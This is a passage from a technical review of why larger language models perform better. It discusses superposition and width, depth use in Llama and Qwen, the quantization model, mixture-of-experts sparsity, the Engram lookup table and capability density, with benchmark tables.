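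The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so finding this in the unembedding shows only that its vectors are spread fairly evenly. The wider models in these families were also deeper, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They expect width and depth to contribute similar amounts to the loss because designers balance the two. They also treat each token as one feature. Shi and colleagues point out that measuring the unembedding doesn't identify what causes the whole network's loss to fall. A narrow output layer can also restrict the probabilities a model can express and weaken the training signal, so width could help for reasons other than interference.

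### When the 1/m rule applies

Some models may be too narrow for this rule to hold. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of toy model on 10,000 features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow models, some features had clear directions and the rest had almost none, even though all features were equally frequent. Widening the model gave more features clear directions, but the loss fell only slowly. Once every feature had a direction, the loss fell approximately as $1/m$.

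With $k$ active features out of $n$, the change happens at a width proportional to

$$k \log \frac{n}{k} .$$

Below that width, giving a feature a direction does more harm through interference than ignoring the feature would. For 100 active features out of a million, the formula gives about 920, well below the widths of current models. But the formula leaves out a constant, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. The threshold is higher when some features are more frequent than others, as in language.

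Guo and colleagues found that, above the critical width, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many signals to recover and twice as many others interfere with each one. If real models resemble the toy model in this respect, text that involves many concepts at once should benefit more from a wider model.

Representing features takes much less width than computing new ones. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit about layers that combine pairs of yes-or-no features, such as "the text is about France" and "the question asks for a capital". If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width. But suppose a network has fixed depth and numerical precision, and its weights can be set to compute any list of such combinations. The list can then contain at most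 about $m^2 / \log m$ combinations, where $m$ is the width. Doubling the width raises this limit nearly fourfold, roughly in line with the number of parameters. A network built for one particular list may need far fewer parameters, because the limit comes from having to handle any list.

### Deeper models and the steps they compute

Liu and colleagues note that models with more than about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth. More layers could let a model compute longer chains of steps before it answers, as in the constructions that need one layer for each step in a chain of facts. The extra layers could also just divide the same computation into smaller steps.

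In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found evidence mostly for the second possibility. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on computations at later tokens. Layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token, but they seem mainly to refine its probabilities.

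The researchers also tested whether harder questions use later layers. They gave each layer $l$ an importance $e_l$, based on its effect on later computation, and calculated the average depth

$$\frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l} .$$

If only layers 10 and 50 mattered, with importances of 3 and 1, the average layer, weighted by importance, would be 20. The measured average did not rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain to answer a question. However, each level of difficulty had only 20 examples.

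To compare models of different depths, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one (the middle layer from the middle layer, for instance). They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

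The linear maps could miss a small but important difference, because the study measures their error over the whole activation. The J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only a small part of an activation, yet the model needs it to chain facts. If the larger Qwen model computed an extra step in a similarly small part of its activations, the maps would predict the rest equally well. The Jacobian lens also found intermediate results in Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic that appeared one after another, at increasing depths. Either the Claude models use their layers differently from Llama and Qwen, or the averages in this study hide such sequences.

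Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models tended to score higher, even after controlling for other measures of size. They also trained small models from scratch on mathematics. These models used later layers for later steps, especially when training didn't require them to predict the wording of the question. This suggests that large models don't use their depth this way partly because they are trained on ordinary text, much of which is unpredictable.

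*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compares width and depth in small transformers trained to search for a route through a network of connections. Between steps, the models passed on a vector instead of writing a token. Increasing the width improved accuracy much more than adding layers. With these intermediate vectors, a model with two layers reached 94.5 per cent accuracy and one with twelve layers 91.2 per cent. Without them, accuracy was 13.8 per cent with two layers, 53.0 per cent with eight and 34.1 per cent with twelve. Extra layers may therefore partly replace intermediate steps, though not reliably.

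### Learning more of the rare skills

A different explanation concerns how many separate skills a model learns. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that prediction depends on a large number of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The model further assumes that each quantum needs the same number of parameters and that the usefulness of the $k$-th one follows a power law:

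$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha + 1)} .$$

A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still loses accuracy wherever it needs one of the others. The loss it could still remove is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{k > n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

Since $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the scaling law. Each new quantum reduces the loss by less than the last because it is rarer. With $\alpha = 0.35$, doubling the parameters leaves 78 per cent of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about seven times as many parameters.

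Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task made up of many separate puzzles. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers also grouped a small language model's predictions by how each would change the weights in training, and some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. But a clustering method divides any data into groups, so the grouping doesn't show that the skills are discrete.

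In the quantization model, the exponent depends on the assumed frequencies of the quanta. The mathematics is the same as in Liu's toy model when that model has little superposition and leaves out rare features completely. Individual tokens can't be the quanta, because their frequencies fall too slowly to give an exponent of 0.35.

Interference and missing skills should affect different predictions. If a larger model gained only by learning more quanta, it would improve only on the rarer skills that a smaller model hadn't learned, whereas reducing interference would slightly improve many predictions. Comparing models of different widths on the same tokens, with depth and training data held fixed, would help separate these effects. Average loss can't separate them because both explanations produce a power law.

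### Storing more and computing more

In an ordinary model, adding parameters increases both how much the model can store and how much it computes for each token. Researchers can vary the two separately in mixture-of-experts models. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the width, the number of experts in each layer from 8 to 256, and the number of experts used for each token from 2 to 16.

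Adding experts while keeping the number used for each token fixed lowered the training loss and steadily improved accuracy on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose and then fell, even as the training loss continued to improve. Accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts for each token did better at mathematics. The results for programming were similar.

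Nakamura and colleagues tried to reverse the decline by taking the most common of 128 sampled answers and, separately, by rewarding correct answers in further training. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many total parameters still did worse than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that spreading a fixed amount of text over more experts gives each one too little to learn from. Memorising a fact takes less varied practice than learning a method that works on new problems.

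All the models were trained on the same amount of text, and the best number of total parameters would probably be higher with more text. Sparsity isn't the only possible cause of the gap between the two kinds of task, since changing the learning rate or the starting weights produced a similar gap. HellaSwag is also a questionable test of memory, because a model can choose a sensible ending to a story it has never seen.

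A larger store can help with reasoning when there is enough data. In a paper published in January 2026, researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University compared four models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens. Replacing the ordinary feed-forward layers with experts increased the total number of parameters from 4.1 billion to 26.7 billion. Accuracy rose by 16 points on TriviaQA and 23 points on GSM8K, although the computation for each token stayed the same. Training tokens per parameter fell from 64 to 10, so these two models lie on either side of the best ratio in Nakamura's experiments.

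### A lookup table for word sequences

That comparison was mainly a test of Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram adds a large table of vectors to a mixture-of-experts model and uses the most recent tokens to look up a few of them. A transformer normally needs several layers to combine the tokens of a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", even though this sequence nearly always refers to the same person. Engram can look up part of that information directly.

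At each position, the program first converts variants such as "Apple" and "apple" to one identifier. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, and a fixed arithmetic rule, called a hash function, turns each sequence into row numbers in several tables. Two different phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share one in all of them. The program joins the rows into a vector $e_t$ and calculates

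$$g_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = g_t\, W_V e_t .$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate $g_t$ is close to 1 when the retrieved vector fits the current activation $h_t$ and close to 0 when it doesn't. A poor fit can occur, for instance, when two phrases share a row. The model then mixes the results from neighbouring positions in a small step and adds them to the residual stream.

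To compare models of equal size, Cheng and colleagues removed some of the experts and moved their 5.7 billion parameters to the table. They also trained a model with a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters. PopQA contains questions about little-known people, places and works, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks. The results table gives the scores in per cent.

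| Test | No experts, 4.1 billion | Experts, 26.7 billion | Experts and Engram, 26.7 billion | Larger Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At equal model size, adding the lookup table raised scores on the reasoning tasks in BBH by 5 points but on PopQA by only 0.2. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is because the early layers don't need to assemble familiar phrases when the table supplies them, which leaves more layers for other work. Activations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without the table, and the logit lens showed that the Engram model's predictions approached their final form at earlier layers.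 These results fit the explanation, but they don't prove that the freed layers caused the better reasoning.

A table can't replace all the experts. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table received about 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. A much larger share left too few experts for computations that depend on context. When the researchers kept the experts and enlarged the table, the loss continued to fall.

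Enlarging the table slows the model only slightly, because the row numbers depend only on the tokens in the text. The program can therefore fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the model uses them. In one test, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 3 per cent.

With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its reading comprehension scores. The researchers infer that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But the model had learned to rely on the table, and the rows may partly serve to identify a name so that later layers can look up facts about it. Removing the rows would then stop the model from recalling even facts stored elsewhere. The tiny gain on PopQA at equal size also suggests that a table doesn't hold many more facts than the experts it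 replaces.

### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

According to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Engram's tables take up 203 gigabytes, 40 per cent of the model's files. When Chen and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4 to about 16 per cent. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table.

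Compressing the tables damaged recall of rare facts most. Storing about one bit per number instead of eight lowered PopQA accuracy by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular. In one case, the original model correctly answered that Anthony Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*, while the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist. The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers", so errors in the rows for the rare name affected the residual stream much more than errors in the row for "The".

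These results suggest that storage and computation can be partly separated. Engineers can add parameters that a model uses only when a particular phrase occurs, and the model then relies heavily on them to recall rare facts. But these parameters also help with reasoning, and recalling a fact still requires the rest of the network.

### Small new models and large old ones

Small models from 2026 match much larger ones from 2023 on many benchmarks. For example, Cheng and colleagues' 26.7-billion-parameter Engram model scored 60.6 per cent on GSM8K, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 56.8 per cent. The Engram model used 3.8 billion parameters for each token and learned from about an eighth as much text.

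On TriviaQA, however, Llama 2 70B scored about 85 per cent and the Engram model 50.7. The exact difference means little because the two teams used different prompts and the newer model was experimental. But a smaller model can evidently catch up in mathematics while remaining far behind in general knowledge.

Under scaling laws, a small model can partly catch up by learning from more text, which reduces the data term $B/D^\beta$. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, while Hoffmann's study found that about 20 per parameter was best for a fixed amount of computation. The size term $A/N^\alpha$ stays the same, so more text of the same kind can't close the whole gap to a larger model trained equally well.

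Developers have also improved the training text, which can change the constants in the formula. They select documents more carefully, write additional exercises, and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. With this last method, called distillation, part of the small model's ability comes from the larger one. Some of the progress on benchmarks may also come from test questions that ended up in the training text.

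*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) measures the overall improvement as capability density. This is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, divided by the given model's actual number of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The paper estimates that the highest density among open models has doubled about every three and a half months.

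That rate can't apply to every ability. If it did, after three years a model with 140 million parameters would match an earlier one with 175 billion, about 1,250 times its size. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model could store only 280 million bits, and no improvement in training would let it recall all the unrelated facts that the large one could hold. A method for solving equations, by contrast, takes up the same space however many equations the model solves with it. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes found that models of a given size have barely improved at recalling obscure facts, as one would expect if density grows mainly through skills that apply to many questions.

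Larger models outperform smaller ones when developers train them equally well and with enough data. Among models from different years, parameter count is a poor guide to mathematical or programming ability, but a much better guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall.

### Complete on Wikipedia and incomplete elsewhere

Knowledge of rare facts continues to grow with model size in Li's tests, even though the strongest models already encode nearly all the facts in WikiProfile. The two results are compatible because they concern different facts. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile may be much more common in the training text than the founding year of an obscure institution.

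Suppose the training text contains 2 million common facts and 98 million rare ones, and models learn the common ones first. A model with room for 10 million facts and one with room for 20 million both store all the common facts, but the smaller model stores 8 million rare ones and the larger stores 18 million. Both score 100 per cent on a test of common facts, and they score about 8 and 18 per cent on a test of rare ones. The common-fact test has reached its ceiling, so it cannot detect that the larger model stores twice as many facts. Only the strongest models are close to such a ceiling on WikiProfile. Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, encoding still grew with size.

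Li's questions also come without the original passage, which WikiProfile uses to test whether a model has stored a fact. Scores on Li's questions may therefore rise with model size partly because larger models recall more of what they have stored. Researchers could separate recall from storage by giving models of several sizes the original passages for Li's questions. If the small models then did nearly as well as the large ones, size would mainly improve recall, but if they still failed, the larger models would have stored more facts.
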